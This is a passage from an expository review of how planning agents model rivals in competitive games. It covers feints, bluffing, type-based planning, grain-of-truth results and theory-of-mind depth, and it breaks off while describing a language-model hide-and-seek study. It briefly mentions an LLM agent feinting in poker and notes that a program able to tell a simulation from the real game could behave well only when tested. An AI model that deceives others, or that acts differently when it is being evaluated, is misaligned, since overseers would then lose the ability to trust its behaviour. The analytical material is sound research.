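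That figure is weak evidence of how well the method protects the car's interests. The experimenter moved the car's starting point closer after the pedestrian won and further away after the pedestrian lost, which would have pushed the results towards an even split. The experiment also included no comparison with a car that always yields. Pedestrians did yield more as the distance shrank, much as the model predicts, but the best fit implied that they valued avoiding a collision at only three seconds of their time. For safety, the car moved at no more than 0.2 metres per second and a passenger could stop it. The passenger made three emergency stops, all because participants were deliberately testing the passenger. These participants said they would have been less aggressive without this safeguard.

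### A feint

In the third example, the rival interferes with what the planner believes. An apple is in either the top or the bottom corner of a grid. The rival has seen where it is, while the planner has only a clue that makes it 80% confident, correctly, that the apple is in the bottom corner. The rival takes one visible step, and then each agent chooses a corner. The planner is faster, so it gets the apple if it chooses correctly.

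The planner assumes that an agent who knows where the apple is will step towards it 90% of the time and mistakenly step away 10% of the time. When the rival steps towards the top, the planner concludes that it is probably heading for an apple there. The planner's odds for the bottom corner fall from 4:1 to 4:9, so it is now 69% confident in the top corner and goes there. The rival then turns round and eats the apple in the bottom corner.

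Without theory of mind, the planner would have followed its clue and won. The feint works because the planner infers how the other agent's beliefs have changed and changes its own to match, which is also how it learns from a cooperative partner. The rival gains from the detour as long as the penalty for the extra steps is smaller than the reward for the apple.

Allowing a 20% chance that the rival always steps the wrong way on purpose would have been enough to keep the planner 61% confident in the bottom corner. At a 44% chance of deception, the step would be no evidence either way, and at higher chances a step towards the top would be evidence for the bottom. A rival that knew the planner was this suspicious could fool it by stepping towards the apple.

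In principle, the planner of Pitliya and colleagues could carry out a feint, but it never considers that the other agent might do the same, because it treats that agent as planning alone. Language-model agents have already used feints in poker, where *Suspicion-Agent* (2023) raised its bet to make the opponent think it held a higher card.

Access to the rival's program might not solve the problem. Kovařík and colleagues note in the 2023 paper that the other party might supply fake source code or change the program after sharing it. A program that can tell a simulation from the real game could also behave well only in the simulation.

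### Which assumptions failed

| Example | The planner's assumption | What can happen in a conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Matching pennies | The opponent is not strategic: it chooses without modelling the planner. | The opponent predicts the planner's move and plays against it. |
| Contested apple | The rival's goals are known. | A rival that would back off pretends to want the apple at any cost. |
| Feint | Behaviour is honest evidence of beliefs and goals. | The rival moves in order to create a false belief. |

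The planner can also do badly in the contested apple case when all three assumptions hold. A rival that can't model other agents satisfies them, because it is not strategic, wants exactly what it seems to want and hides nothing. The planner predicts the rival's behavior correctly and makes the best response, but still gets 1 while the rival gets 5.

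## What the model of the other agent must contain

The planner of Pitliya and colleagues considers only one hypothesis about the other agent, that it has known preferences, plans alone and hides nothing. This hypothesis excludes bluffing, feinting and simulating the planner, so the planner would never infer them, however long it watched. A model for conflict needs more hypotheses, and a way of choosing among them that still works when the other agent is trying to choose among hypotheses about the planner.

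### One belief per agent

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues designed factorised active inference for repeated games in which the players may have competing objectives. Each player's generative model has one hidden variable, or factor, for each agent in the game. The factor for an opponent represents how inclined that opponent is to make each move. After every round, the player sees what everyone did and revises its beliefs by minimising variational free energy. For one opponent, this is

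F = D( Q(s) ‖ P(s) ) − E[ ln P(o | s) ]

Here s is the opponent's hidden tendency, o is the move it has just made, P(s) is the player's belief before the round, and Q(s) is the player's belief afterwards. The first term penalizes changing the belief. The second, averaged over Q(s), penalizes beliefs under which the observed move was unlikely.

Suppose the focal agent thinks an opponent is equally likely to be a cooperator, who cooperates 90% of the time, or a defector, who cooperates 20% of the time. The opponent then defects. If the focal agent kept its belief at 50%, the variational free energy, F, would be 1.26. F reaches its minimum of 0.80 when the agent lowers its belief that the opponent is a cooperator to 11%, the same probability Bayes' rule gives.

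With several opponents, F is a sum of one term per opponent, so the agent can update its beliefs one opponent at a time. Ten opponents with two moves each have 1,024 possible combinations of moves, but separate beliefs need only ten probabilities.

Separate beliefs about each opponent cannot represent opponents who act together. For example, two rivals might be able to take the focal agent's apple only if both rush at once. They privately toss one coin to decide whether both rush or both hold back. The focal agent will correctly learn that each rival rushes half the time, but if it treats them as independent, it will estimate the chance of a joint rush at 25% instead of the true 50%.

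### Choosing before the other move is known

The factorised model represents payoffs as preferences over joint outcomes, which are combinations of everyone's moves. To score a move, a player predicts what each opponent will do, works out how likely each joint outcome is, and averages its preferences over those outcomes, weighted by their probability.

When players move at the same time, a planner should average over the other agent's possible actions before choosing its own. Take matching pennies against an opponent who tosses a fair coin. A planner that picks the winning reply to each outcome and then averages will value the game at 1 per round, because it wrongly assumes it can see the other coin before choosing. Averaging first gives the right value, 0. Pitliya and colleagues' planner also averages first. In a cooperative task the mistake may do little harm, because partners often take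 turns or signal what they are about to do, but a rival has good reason to do neither.

### Tendencies and goals

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues tested their model on games with two and three players and changed the payoffs during play, so the players had to adapt to new payoffs as well as to one another.

Knowing an opponent's goals, and not only its tendencies, matters when the payoffs change. An opponent that yields in Chicken to avoid a crash has no reason to cooperate once the payoffs become those of a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the focal agent has seen this opponent cooperate 20 times in a row. If the agent simply counts moves, starting from one imaginary observation of each, it estimates the chance of cooperation at about 95%, and it would have to see 20 defections before that estimate fell to 50%. An agent that modelled the opponent's preferences, and knew how they had changed,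 could predict defection immediately.

Starting beliefs can matter as much as payoffs. Suppose one player in Chicken starts out 80% sure that the other will dare, while the second is only 40% sure that the first will. A player yields when it is more than two-thirds sure that the other will dare, so the first yields and the second dares. Each then sees what it expected, so this pattern can last indefinitely, with the first player getting 1 per round and the second getting 5.

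### What is best for each and what is best for all

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also summed the expected free energies of all the players. They used the total to map which conditions lead to which equilibrium in games with several equilibria, and found that the group does not necessarily minimise the total.

The prisoner's dilemma shows how this can happen. If we ignore information gain and both players choose with a softmax at a precision of 1, each minimises a free energy equal to its negative expected payoff plus a penalty for departing from random choice. With the payoffs used earlier, play is stable when each cooperates 23% of the time and earns about 1.6 per round. If one planner chose both players' policies to minimise the total free energy, each player would cooperate 80% of the time and earn about 2.8. The players don't reach this outcome when they choose separately, because each can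 lower its own free energy by defecting more.

*Free-Energy Equilibria* (Hyland and colleagues, 2024) compares the same two situations in general terms. A free-energy equilibrium is a joint policy, one policy for each agent, in which every agent minimises its own free energy. The paper proposes to study cooperation by contrasting these equilibria with how the agents would act if they minimised free energy jointly. The framework also allows agents to have wrong models of the world, so an equilibrium can depend on a false belief. For example, a driver might keep yielding to someone who would have backed down.

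An equilibrium is therefore not always desirable. *The Physics and Metaphysics of Social Powers* (2025) warns that interactions with many free-energy equilibria may settle on ones where a few agents control others in ways that harm them.

*Coalition Free Energy and Adaptive Precision in Multi-Agent Cooperation* (2026) defines a collective free energy over the coalitions that agents might form. It is lowest when the probability of each coalition rises exponentially with the coalition's value. This differs from the sum of the players' own expected free energies, so a claim that a group "minimises free energy" is unclear unless it specifies which quantity is minimised.

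None of these equilibrium concepts specifies which policy a focal agent's opponent has. Free-energy minimisation does already involve an opponent in one sense. Ortega and Lee (2014) proved in *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* that a single agent's free-energy choice is equivalent to a game against an imaginary adversary. The adversary can lower the utility of the agent's options but incurs an exponential penalty for doing so, and its best strategy is to make all the options equally attractive.

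This is a reason to choose with some randomness, but the imaginary adversary is a poor substitute for a real opponent. Its power depends on the agent's precision, not on what the real opponent knows. In the earlier matching pennies example, a planner with a precision of 1 still lost 0.38 per round to an opponent that simulated it.

### A model with no separate opponent

*An analytical model of active inference in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Demekas, Heins and Klein, 2023) gives the agent no separate model of its opponent. The only hidden state is the joint outcome of the last round, which has four possibilities: both cooperated (CC), only the opponent defected (CD), only the agent defected (DC) or both defected (DD). The agent values these at 3, 1, 4 and 2 respectively. It learns how likely each outcome is in the next round, given the last outcome and its own action.

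The researchers made two identical agents of this kind play each other. Both always took the action with the best score and began by treating every transition as equally likely. The game then went through three phases.

1. **Defection.** Defecting promises an average of 3 (half of 4 plus 2), and cooperating only 2 (half of 3 plus 1), so both agents defect. They keep getting DD, and each gradually loses hope that defecting will lead to DC.
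2. **Alternation.** Eventually cooperation looks better, and both agents switch in the same round. But neither has yet tried defecting after CC, so both still expect that it might bring the prize of DC. They defect, get DD again and return to cooperation.
3. **Cooperation.** After enough of these disappointments, both agents expect defection to lead to DD whatever came before, and they cooperate for good.

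Demekas and colleagues derived approximate formulas for when each change happens. Both times are inversely proportional to the learning rate, which sets how much the agent revises its beliefs after each round. The agents eventually learn Pavlov, a well-known strategy that cooperates if both players made the same move in the last round and defects otherwise. The researchers confirmed this by switching off an agent's learning and letting it play against an opponent that moved at random.

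Two identical agents without any randomness always make the same move in the same round. Each one learns that the other cooperates when it cooperates and defects when it defects. The model treats this correlation between simultaneous choices as if the agent's choice caused the other's, so we can't conclude that the agents have learned to fear retaliation.

The correlation breaks down when the agents differ. If one has a higher learning rate, it tries cooperation first, while the other is still defecting, so the fast learner is punished for cooperating and the slow one is rewarded for defecting. Some such pairs still reached lasting cooperation, but others stayed in mutual defection. Similar learning rates generally helped, though the pattern was irregular. Adding randomness to the choice of action let agents reach cooperation with more combinations of learning rates, because they experienced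 outcomes they would otherwise never have seen.

An opponent that tries to exploit the agent would be worse than one that only learns at a different speed. Against someone who always defects, a Pavlov player that has stopped learning will alternate between cooperating and defecting. With the payoffs used earlier, it averages 0.5 per round and the defector averages 3, as much as the defector would earn from mutual cooperation. An agent that was still learning could correct this, but it would have to relearn each transition from experience because its model cannot represent the hypothesis that the opponent always defects.

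Besides predicting the other player's next move, the agent has to model how that player's future moves depend on what the agent does now, as the tit-for-tat example showed.

### Planning over types

A type is one hypothesis about the other agent's preferences, beliefs and way of choosing. A planner can hold several types, give each a probability and update those probabilities as it observes the other agent's behaviour.

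*Combining a Meta-Policy and Monte-Carlo Planning for Scalable Type-Based Reasoning* (Schwartz, Kurniawati and Hutter, 2023) represents each type of agent as a complete policy, which turns everything an agent has seen and done into probabilities for its next action. Tit-for-tat, for example, is a type. The paper's planner, POTMMCP, is given the possible types and how common each one is, but not the other agent's type or observations, or the full state of the environment. It therefore keeps a joint belief over the state of the environment and the other agent's type and history. The history matters because two agents of the same type may act differently if they have seen different things.

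Before play begins, the researchers simulate 1,000 games for each pairing of ready-made policies and record the average payoffs. They use these averages to build a "meta-policy", a rule that recommends policies for the planner to use against each type. The rule uses a softmax, so it mostly recommends the policy with the highest average payoff but gives the others some weight, in case one of them becomes better partway through a game.

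During play, the planner repeats the following steps until its time for the move runs out.

1. It draws one combination of state, type and history from its belief, and supposes for the moment that this is the truth.
2. It simulates the game forwards. The other agent acts as its supposed type would, while the planner tries out its own actions, favouring those that the meta-policy recommends or that have done well so far.
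3. When the simulation reaches a new position, the planner estimates the position's value with one of the ready-made policies. It carries this value back up the tree.

The planner then takes the action it has explored most, observes what happens and updates its belief. The simulations never use the other agent's true type, so the plan depends only on information the planner has.

Schwartz and colleagues tested POTMMCP on all three kinds of game. In a mixed-motive driving game, each agent tries to reach its destination without a crash. In a zero-sum pursuit game, an evader tries to reach safety without being seen. In a cooperative hunting game, two or four predators must work together to catch prey. The other agents used policies from a set of four or five that the researchers had trained in advance.

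Given the same planning time, POTMMCP beat an adapted version of the previous best method in every environment. With 20 seconds per move, it searched about 13 steps ahead, compared with about 5 for the older method. The deeper search helped most when the planner was the evader, whose early choice of path affects its chances much later. In two environments, POTMMCP also matched a benchmark that was given the other agent's type and used the best ready-made policy against that type. The probability POTMMCP assigned to the correct type rose as games went on. With the number of types increased to 15 in the driving and pursuit games, it still clearly outperformed the meta-policy used without search.

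So the method isn't limited to cooperation, but the zero-sum result is weaker evidence than it may seem because it measures payoff against particular opponents, not worst-case loss. The pursuer's policy came from the set already available to the planner and did not change in response to being modelled. Schwartz and colleagues prove that with enough search the planner approaches the best possible policy for its set of types and its prior, but they leave opponents outside the set to future work.

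A rival may also change type once the planner is convinced. Suppose a rival in Chicken is one of two types, one that yields 90% of the time and one that yields 10% of the time, and the planner starts by thinking them equally likely. After ten yields in a row, the odds in favour of the type that usually yields are about 3.5 billion to 1. If the rival then starts to dare, the planner must see ten dares before the odds return to even.

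If the planner allows a 5% chance of a switch between rounds, it can never begin a round more than 95% sure of either type. Two dares are then enough to make the daring type more likely. The disadvantage is that the planner never fully trusts a reliable opponent, however long its record.

### The grain of truth

If a planner initially gives a type zero probability, no amount of evidence can raise it. For example, an opponent in matching pennies might alternate between heads and tails, starting with heads. A planner whose only types are "always heads", "always tails" and "tosses a coin" will soon settle on the coin and predict 50% forever. If it had given 1% to alternation and the other 99% to the coin, it would be about 91% confident in alternation after ten rounds, and could win nearly every round from then on.

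In *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, Kalai and Lehrer (1993) considered players who repeat a game indefinitely, know their own payoffs, update their beliefs by Bayes' rule and maximise their expected payoff. They showed that if the players' initial beliefs are compatible with the strategies they all actually use, the players will eventually predict the game accurately and play approximately as in a Nash equilibrium. The players meet this condition if their beliefs contain a "grain of truth", meaning that each gives some positive probability, however small, to the others' true strategies.

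The condition is sufficient but not necessary for convergence. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Convergence to Nash Equilibrium* (Sandroni, 2000) gives a different condition, "almost absolute continuity", that is both. The theorem also doesn't guarantee a good equilibrium, since players who accurately predict each other's defection in the prisoner's dilemma have converged too.

Including a great many types may not be enough to meet the condition, because the other agent chooses its strategy in response to its own beliefs. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes the problem as finding a reasonably large set of strategies that also contains the best strategies for players who believe the other players' strategies come from that set.

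Kalai and Lehrer's original paper gives one small set of strategies that works, for a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each strategy in the set cooperates until some fixed round and defects from then on, or defects earlier if the other player does. For a player who expects a strategy from this set, the best reply is also in the set. At the other extreme, the set of all possible strategies contains everything a rival could do, but it is too large for any useful prior to cover.

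Two copies of Pitliya and colleagues' planner would fail the test, because each assumes that the other plans alone when both are modelling each other. Adding a type that models the planner would help against the present version, but the improved planner would itself be a new kind of agent, missing from its own list of types. The same problem would recur with each added level of reasoning.

### Why rivals are hard to predict

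*On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (Foster and Young, 2001) explains the difficulty using a version of matching pennies in which the prizes are snacks and drinks, and neither player knows how much the other likes each prize. Player A wants the coins to match, and player B wants them to differ. Suppose B seems to be alternating between heads and tails and is due to show tails. A therefore plans to show tails too. But if B is good at predicting, B will foresee this and show heads, making A's prediction wrong.

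For both players to predict well, at least one of them would have to randomise. A perfectly rational player randomises only if both options have the same expected payoff. With tastes drawn from a continuous range, the chance of an exact tie is zero. So in any round, at least one player is predicting badly.

A broad prior doesn't help if it leaves out the other player's actual strategy. Each player might start with the belief that the other is tossing a coin with a fixed bias, and consider every possible bias. But the other player is rational and acts on its own changing beliefs, so it shows heads for certain in some rounds and tails for certain in others. The prior gives this strategy no weight because it only includes coins whose bias stays the same.

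The simple version of this argument assumes that players care only about the current round. Foster and Young extend it to players who plan ahead, and prove that in some games at least one player will never learn to predict the other, whatever learning rule they use. An outside observer might still see the average frequencies of heads and tails approach the equilibrium, but this does little to help a planner predict the next move.

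The theorem does not strictly apply to softmax planners, because they randomise even when one option is better. If their precision is low enough, their choice probabilities change smoothly with their beliefs, and two of them could in principle predict each other's probabilities. However, they knowingly choose the worse option some of the time, and as their precision rises they become more like Foster and Young's rational players.

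### Agents that include themselves in the model

Wyeth and colleagues solve the problem in theory with a reflective oracle, which all the players can consult about what any program is likely to do, including programs that themselves consult the oracle. Normally, such questions lead to an endless loop of one player simulating another who is simulating the first. The oracle avoids this by answering at random when the probability exactly equals the threshold in the question.

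For example, a program might query the oracle about which letter, A or B, the program is more likely to output, and then output the other one. Any definite answer would be wrong. If the oracle answers with a fair coin, the program outputs each letter half the time, and the answer is consistent. Randomising avoids the same problem in matching pennies.

With the oracle, Wyeth and colleagues construct a set of strategies that includes every strategy a computer could carry out and the best strategies for players with any reasonable prior over the set. When the game is known and repeats, Bayesian players with such priors eventually play an approximate Nash equilibrium. When they don't know the game, they can still reach one by Thompson sampling, in which each player draws one hypothesis at random from its beliefs and acts for a while as if it were true.

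This is compatible with Foster and Young's theorem because the theorem holds with probability one when payoffs come from a continuous range, and the computable games that Wyeth and colleagues consider are a vanishingly small share of that range. A more practical limitation is that all players need the same oracle. A program can approximate the oracle more and more closely, but it cannot determine how close it has come. The result shows that it is logically possible for rivals to predict each other, but it does not provide a planner that anyone could run.

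In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) build on the same device but also have each agent predict its own actions. Their agents hold beliefs about "universes", each of which contains the agent, its environment and all the other agents. An agent's own behaviour can then be evidence about others. For example, two copies of the same program will probably do the same thing in the same situation.

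In a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy, standard game theory recommends defection, because neither player's choice affects the other's. The agents of Meulemans and colleagues instead follow evidential decision theory, which recommends the action that would be the best news to learn one had taken. An agent that learns it has cooperated also learns that its copy has, so these agents cooperate. The agents of Demekas and colleagues reached much the same result by learning a correlation without a model of what caused it.

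A rival could exploit such reasoning. Suppose an agent thinks the other will make the same move as itself with probability *m*. With the payoffs used earlier, cooperating has an expected payoff of 3*m* and defecting 5 − 4*m*, so cooperating looks better whenever *m* is above 5/7 (about 71%). An opponent that made itself seem similar enough and then defected would earn 5, while the agent would earn 0.

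The prior that Meulemans and colleagues use makes this more of a concern. It favours simple universes, and a universe with similar agents takes less information to describe than one with dissimilar agents, so the agent leans towards expecting similarity before it has seen any evidence. This may be reasonable among copies of one AI model or members of one species. Meulemans and colleagues also prove that the agent's predictions converge to the truth when the true universe is among its hypotheses. But convergence may take many rounds, and a rival may need only one round to exploit a wrong prediction.

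### Design changes for conflict

The table contrasts assumptions that are common in planners built for cooperation with what a planner needs when goals may conflict.

| Modelling choice | Cooperative default | Change for conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | The other agent has one known set of preferences, or shares the planner's goal. | Keep several types with different preferences, including agents that bluff. Model goals as well as tendencies, so that predictions can survive a change in payoffs. |
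| Simultaneous moves | The planner predicts the other's move and fits its own around it. | Average over the other's possible moves before choosing, and allow for the other to be predicting the planner at the same time. |
| Dependence between agents | Other agents act independently, or act alike because they share a goal. | Allow for rivals who coordinate in secret. Treat the planner's own choice as evidence about the other's only if there is good reason to think they are similar. |
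| Adaptation | The other agent's way of choosing is fixed. | Include types that respond to past moves, learn, and model the planner. Allow for a change of type during play. |
| Reliability of observed behaviour | Actions are honest evidence of beliefs and goals. | Include types that act in order to mislead, and give them some weight from the start. |

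## How many levels of reasoning about the other help

A planner's designers can add another level of reasoning about the other agent, but its rival's designers can do the same. In simulations, most of the benefit comes from the first two levels. Tests on language models suggest that even the first level is hard to get right when an agent must infer its opponent's beliefs from the opponent's moves.

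### Beliefs about beliefs

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is the standard mathematical description of an agent that must act without seeing the true state of its environment. It consists of a generative model and a payoff for each action in each state.

*A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2011) illustrates this with a game in which one door hides a prize and the other hides a tiger. The player gains 10 for opening the door with the prize, loses 100 for opening the door with the tiger, and loses 1 for listening. A player that listens hears a growl, which comes from the tiger's side 85% of the time. On its last move, the player should open a door only if it is more than 90% sure that the tiger is behind the other one. Starting from even odds, one growl makes it 85% sure, and two growls from the same side make it 97%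 sure.

If a second player can also open doors, two growls are weaker evidence, because that player may have changed the situation between the growls. An ordinary POMDP can include the second player only as noise, such as a 10% chance per turn that each door opens. Since the amount of noise is fixed, the first player never learns what the second player is like.

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi's solution is the interactive POMDP, in which each hidden state combines a state of the environment with a model of the other agent. The simplest models contain no beliefs or goals. In Pitliya and colleagues' baseline condition, for example, each agent assumed that the other chose every action with equal probability. More sophisticated models, called types, describe an agent that chooses rationally.

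The other agent's beliefs may include a model of the focal agent, which may include a model of the other agent, and so on forever. No program can solve this infinite version exactly, so Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi also define a finite version in which each agent models the other as reasoning less deeply than itself, down to an agent that doesn't model other minds at all.

Even the finite version requires a lot of computation. *Interactive POMDP Lite* (2013) lists three reasons: the space of possible beliefs about beliefs is enormous, the number of possible plans grows exponentially with the number of steps ahead, and nesting makes both problems worse. According to *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences*, an agent that considers 10 possible models of the other has to solve 10 planning problems to reason one level deep, 100 for two levels and 1,000 for three.

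The depth of reasoning may not be the main source of difficulty in every formalism. Van de Pol, van Rooij and Szymanik (2018), in *Parameterized Complexity of Theory of Mind Reasoning in Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, proved that theory-of-mind reasoning in their logic is intractable, but not because of the depth of nesting. Their proof concerns updating beliefs about beliefs, so a planner that also has to work out the best action at every level may still need a lot of computation for each level.

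### Where to start counting

This section numbers levels of reasoning by order of theory of mind. An order-0 agent predicts the other agent from its past behaviour, without attributing beliefs or goals to it. An order-1 agent attributes beliefs and goals to the other agent and models it as order 0. In general, an order-*k* agent models the other as order *k* − 1. Pitliya and colleagues' planner is an order-1 agent.

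Economists more often write about "level-*k*" reasoning, and their level 0 is usually a player who does not respond to the opponent. In *A neural signature of adaptive mentalization*, level-0 players favour whichever move stands out. If rock stands out, a level-1 player chooses paper to beat it, and a level-2 player chooses scissors to beat the paper. An agent with zero-order theory of mind already responds to its opponent's habits, so it is more like a level-1 player. People found to reason at "level 2" may therefore be using first-order theory of mind.

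### Rock, paper, scissors

Suppose both players have mostly played paper so far. The table shows what a focal agent of each order would play next if it relied entirely on its deepest level of reasoning.

| Order | The focal agent's prediction | Its move |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The opponent has mostly played paper and will do so again. | Scissors |
| 1 | The opponent expects me to play paper again, so it will play scissors. | Rock |
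| 2 | The opponent expects me to play scissors against its paper, so it will play rock. | Paper |
| 3 | The opponent expects me to play rock against its scissors, so it will play paper. | Scissors |

Each order beats the one directly below it. But the second-order agent's paper loses to the zero-order agent's scissors, and the third-order agent's scissors lose to the first-order agent's rock. The aim is to be exactly one level above the opponent, and an agent that reasons too deeply can do worse than one that doesn't reason about minds at all. Yoshida, Dolan and Friston (2008) pointed out in *Game Theory of Mind* that when players can reason only to a limited depth, each has to estimate the other's depth to respond well.

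### Simulated contests

De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2013), in *How much does it help to know what she knows you know?*, simulated agents that make this estimate as they play. An agent of order 2 makes all three predictions its abilities allow, and assigns a confidence between 0 and 1 to each one that uses theory of mind. To combine a prediction with what it already believes, it multiplies its existing probabilities by 1 minus its confidence, then adds the confidence to the probability of the predicted move.

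For example, an agent might think from past play that its opponent will choose rock with probability 0.5, paper with probability 0.3 and scissors with probability 0.2. Using first-order reasoning, the agent predicts paper, and it has a confidence of 0.9 in that reasoning. The combined probabilities are 0.05 for rock, 0.93 for paper and 0.02 for scissors, so the agent plays scissors.

The agent then sees the opponent's move and adjusts its confidence by an amount that depends on its learning speed. With a learning speed of 0.6, a confidence of 0.9 rises to 0.96 after a correct prediction and falls to 0.36 after a wrong one. Confidence in a deeper level rises only when that level is right and every shallower use of theory of mind is wrong, which makes the agent less likely to overestimate its opponent. All confidences start at zero, so every agent begins by playing as if it were order 0.

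The researchers used four zero-sum games. The first was rock, paper, scissors. The second had five moves, each beaten by exactly one other. The third also had five moves, but each was beaten by two others, so there were two best replies to any move. The fourth was a bidding game in which each player had five tokens, numbered 1 to 5, and used one per round. The higher token won the round, so playing the 5 early left a player weaker later.

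In most of the contests, first-order agents clearly beat zero-order agents, and second-order agents clearly beat first-order agents. In rock-paper-scissors, first-order agents won almost every round against zero-order agents when both learned quickly. A zero-order agent that learns quickly is easy to predict because it bases its next move largely on its opponent's last move. The game without a unique best reply was harder for agents with theory of mind, and second-order agents that learned slowly even lost to first-order agents.

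A third level helped only a little. In the bidding game, where scores could range from −1 to 1, order-3 agents averaged more than 0.1 against order-2 agents only when the order-2 agents did not learn at all. A fourth level gave almost no advantage, and in rock, paper, scissors the winner was generally whichever agent learned faster.

The extra level helped little in the five-move games too, so the cycle in the table, where three moves allow only three different predictions, does not seem to explain this. De Weerd and colleagues suggest another reason. When agents of orders 2 and 3 meet, both work their way up to second-order play. The second-order agent then has no model that fits its opponent. All its predictions fail, so it loses confidence and goes back to simple play. The third-order agent moves down to exploit this, but the second-order agent can recognise that behaviour and becomes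 confident again. These repeated changes of strategy make the second-order agent hard to predict.

These contests measure payoff against opponents of one particular design, not worst-case loss. Their results also depend on each agent always choosing the move it thinks best. The researchers suggest that an agent could protect itself from deeper reasoners by choosing with some randomness. In rock, paper, scissors, an equilibrium player would average a payoff of zero against an opponent of any order.

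### Negotiating on unfamiliar ground

In a later study, *Higher-order theory of mind is especially useful in unpredictable negotiations* (2022), De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij simulated a mixed-motive game with three players on a five-by-five board of coloured tiles. Each player wants to reach a goal tile and needs chips of the right colours to move. A player scores 50 points for reaching the goal, loses 10 for every tile short of it, and gains 5 for each spare chip.

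Two players, the allocator and the competitor, simultaneously offer to trade chips with a third, the responder. The responder accepts whichever offer is best for it, or neither. The allocator and the responder can both gain from a trade, but the allocator has to make the responder a better offer than the competitor does. In one example, a trade raises the allocator's score from −15 to 50 and the responder's from −5 to 55.

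The agents played about a thousand games in each of three environments. In the most predictable one, the board, chips and goals never changed. In another, only the goals changed. In the least predictable one, everything changed with each game. Each of the board's 25 tiles could be any of five colours, so there were about 300 quadrillion possible boards.

Theory of mind mattered much more when the agents could not rely on experience. On the unchanging board, against a zero-order competitor, a zero-order allocator gained about 15 points from negotiating and a first-order allocator gained 16.8. On new boards, the zero-order allocator had no useful experience, so it demanded all the chips and gained nothing, while a first-order allocator gained 22. Second- and third-order reasoning brought some further benefit, especially when the competitor also used theory of mind, but fourth-order reasoning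 did not.

On the unchanging board, the responder benefited when both the allocator and the competitor were order 2 instead of order 0. Its gain rose from 21.4 to 28.1 points, while the gains of the other two fell slightly, from 15.0 to 14.4 each. The total for all three players rose by about 5.5 points. An allocator did better when it reasoned more deeply than its competitor, but when both reasoned more deeply, competition between them removed that advantage.

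De Weerd and colleagues think their result explains why deeper theory of mind usually helps more in competition than in cooperation. Rivals try to be unpredictable, which makes past behaviour a poor guide, while partners try to be predictable. The form of the negotiation also matters. In an earlier version of the game, where two agents took turns making offers on the same board, deeper reasoning did not reliably raise scores.

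### When both players reason too well

In some mixed-motive games, both players do worse when both reason deeply. In the centipede game, two players alternate turns. On each turn, a player either takes the larger share of a pot, which ends the game, or passes, which makes the pot grow. Suppose there are six turns. A player who takes on the first turn gets 4 and the other gets 1, and both amounts double with every pass.

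On the last turn, the second player does better to take 128 than to pass and get 64. The first player can foresee this and should take 64 on the fifth turn instead of waiting to get 32. The second player can foresee that and should take on the fourth turn, and so on back to the first turn. If both follow the argument to its end, the first player takes 4 at once and the second gets 1, whereas two players who never thought about it might have got 32 and 128.

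In *Evolution of a theory of mind* (2024), Lenaerts, Saponara and colleagues studied which strategies would evolve in a population that plays this game. A strategy has two parts: the turn on which the agent would take if it didn't reason about the other player, and the number of reasoning steps it then applies. The researchers found that natural selection favours limited reasoning, provided that agents sometimes make mistakes and higher gains tempt them to wait. Their short account in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes these mistakes as mismatches between what agents believe, intend and do.

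With the numbers above, even a small chance that the other player will fail to reason correctly can keep the game going. If a player passes and the other takes next, the first player gets half of what it could have taken. If the other passes too, the first player can get four times what it could have taken. Passing is therefore worthwhile whenever the chance that the other player will pass is more than one in seven.

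*Evolution favours positively biased reasoning in sequential interactions with high future gains* (2025) extends this work to biased reasoning and, as its title indicates, finds that a positive bias can be an advantage. Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau (2014), in *Theory of Mind*, asked more generally whether people's limited depth of reasoning might be an adaptation instead of a defect. In the centipede game, a planner that correctly expected its partner to be a little careless could earn far more than one that assumed perfect reasoning.

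### How deeply people reason

Estimates of how deeply people reason about others are low. De Weerd and colleagues cite one analysis of one-shot games that found an average of 1.5 steps of reasoning and another that found an average closer to 0.5. Both averages are below first-order theory of mind on the economists' numbering.

People can reason more deeply when an opponent gives them a reason to. *What Drives People's Choices in Turn-Taking Games, if not Game-Theoretic Rationality?* (2017) describes a negotiation experiment in which participants unknowingly played against computer agents. They used second-order theory of mind much more against a second-order agent than against agents of order 0 or 1. Other work it discusses suggests that people don't spontaneously start at higher orders. A planner that estimates a person's depth of reasoning from their first few moves may therefore have to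 revise its estimate later, partly because its own play can change that depth.

A test of reasoning ability does not necessarily predict how well someone will play. Nguyen, Flagg and Gonzalez (2025), in *Exploring the Role of Theory of Mind in Human Decision Making*, had 433 people play 20 rounds of rock, paper, scissors. Some played against a bot that repeated a winning move and changed a losing one according to a fixed rule. Others faced a bot that followed its rule for losing moves only 80% of the time, and the rest played each other. Participants also took seven tests related to theory of mind, one of which used short stories to ask about beliefs nested up to five deep.

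Only the nested-belief test significantly predicted scores in the game, and only against the fully predictable bot. People who did one standard deviation better on the test scored about a quarter of a standard deviation higher against that bot. This is odd if the test measures skill at inferring beliefs, because the bot had none. The link may reflect general ability, which the 2017 paper notes is correlated with deeper strategic reasoning.

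When Nguyen and colleagues combined the tests statistically, they found a factor that did predict higher scores against the less predictable bot and against people. The factor included tests of nested beliefs, recognising emotions from photographs of eyes, and spatial reasoning. Against people, the effect was smaller and the factor didn't predict how accurately participants anticipated their opponent's moves. The study supports a link between broad reasoning ability and success in this game, but it doesn't show which order of theory of mind the players used.

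### Language models play hide-and-seek

In *Beyond Successful Play*, Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026) tested language models against programs with exactly known beliefs, so they could check the models' predictions against what their opponents believed. This is rarely possible in experiments on people. The game was hide-and-seek with two hiding places, which is matching pennies with the seeker as the player who wants to match.

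Some opponents were agents of orders 0, 1 and 2 that update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. They were built on a model that *The Social Bayesian Brain* had earlier used to generate opponents for people. Other opponents were simpler programs, such as one that repeats a choice after a win and switches after a loss. In each condition, a language model played 20 matches of 50 rounds. It was given the history of the match but not the type of opponent.

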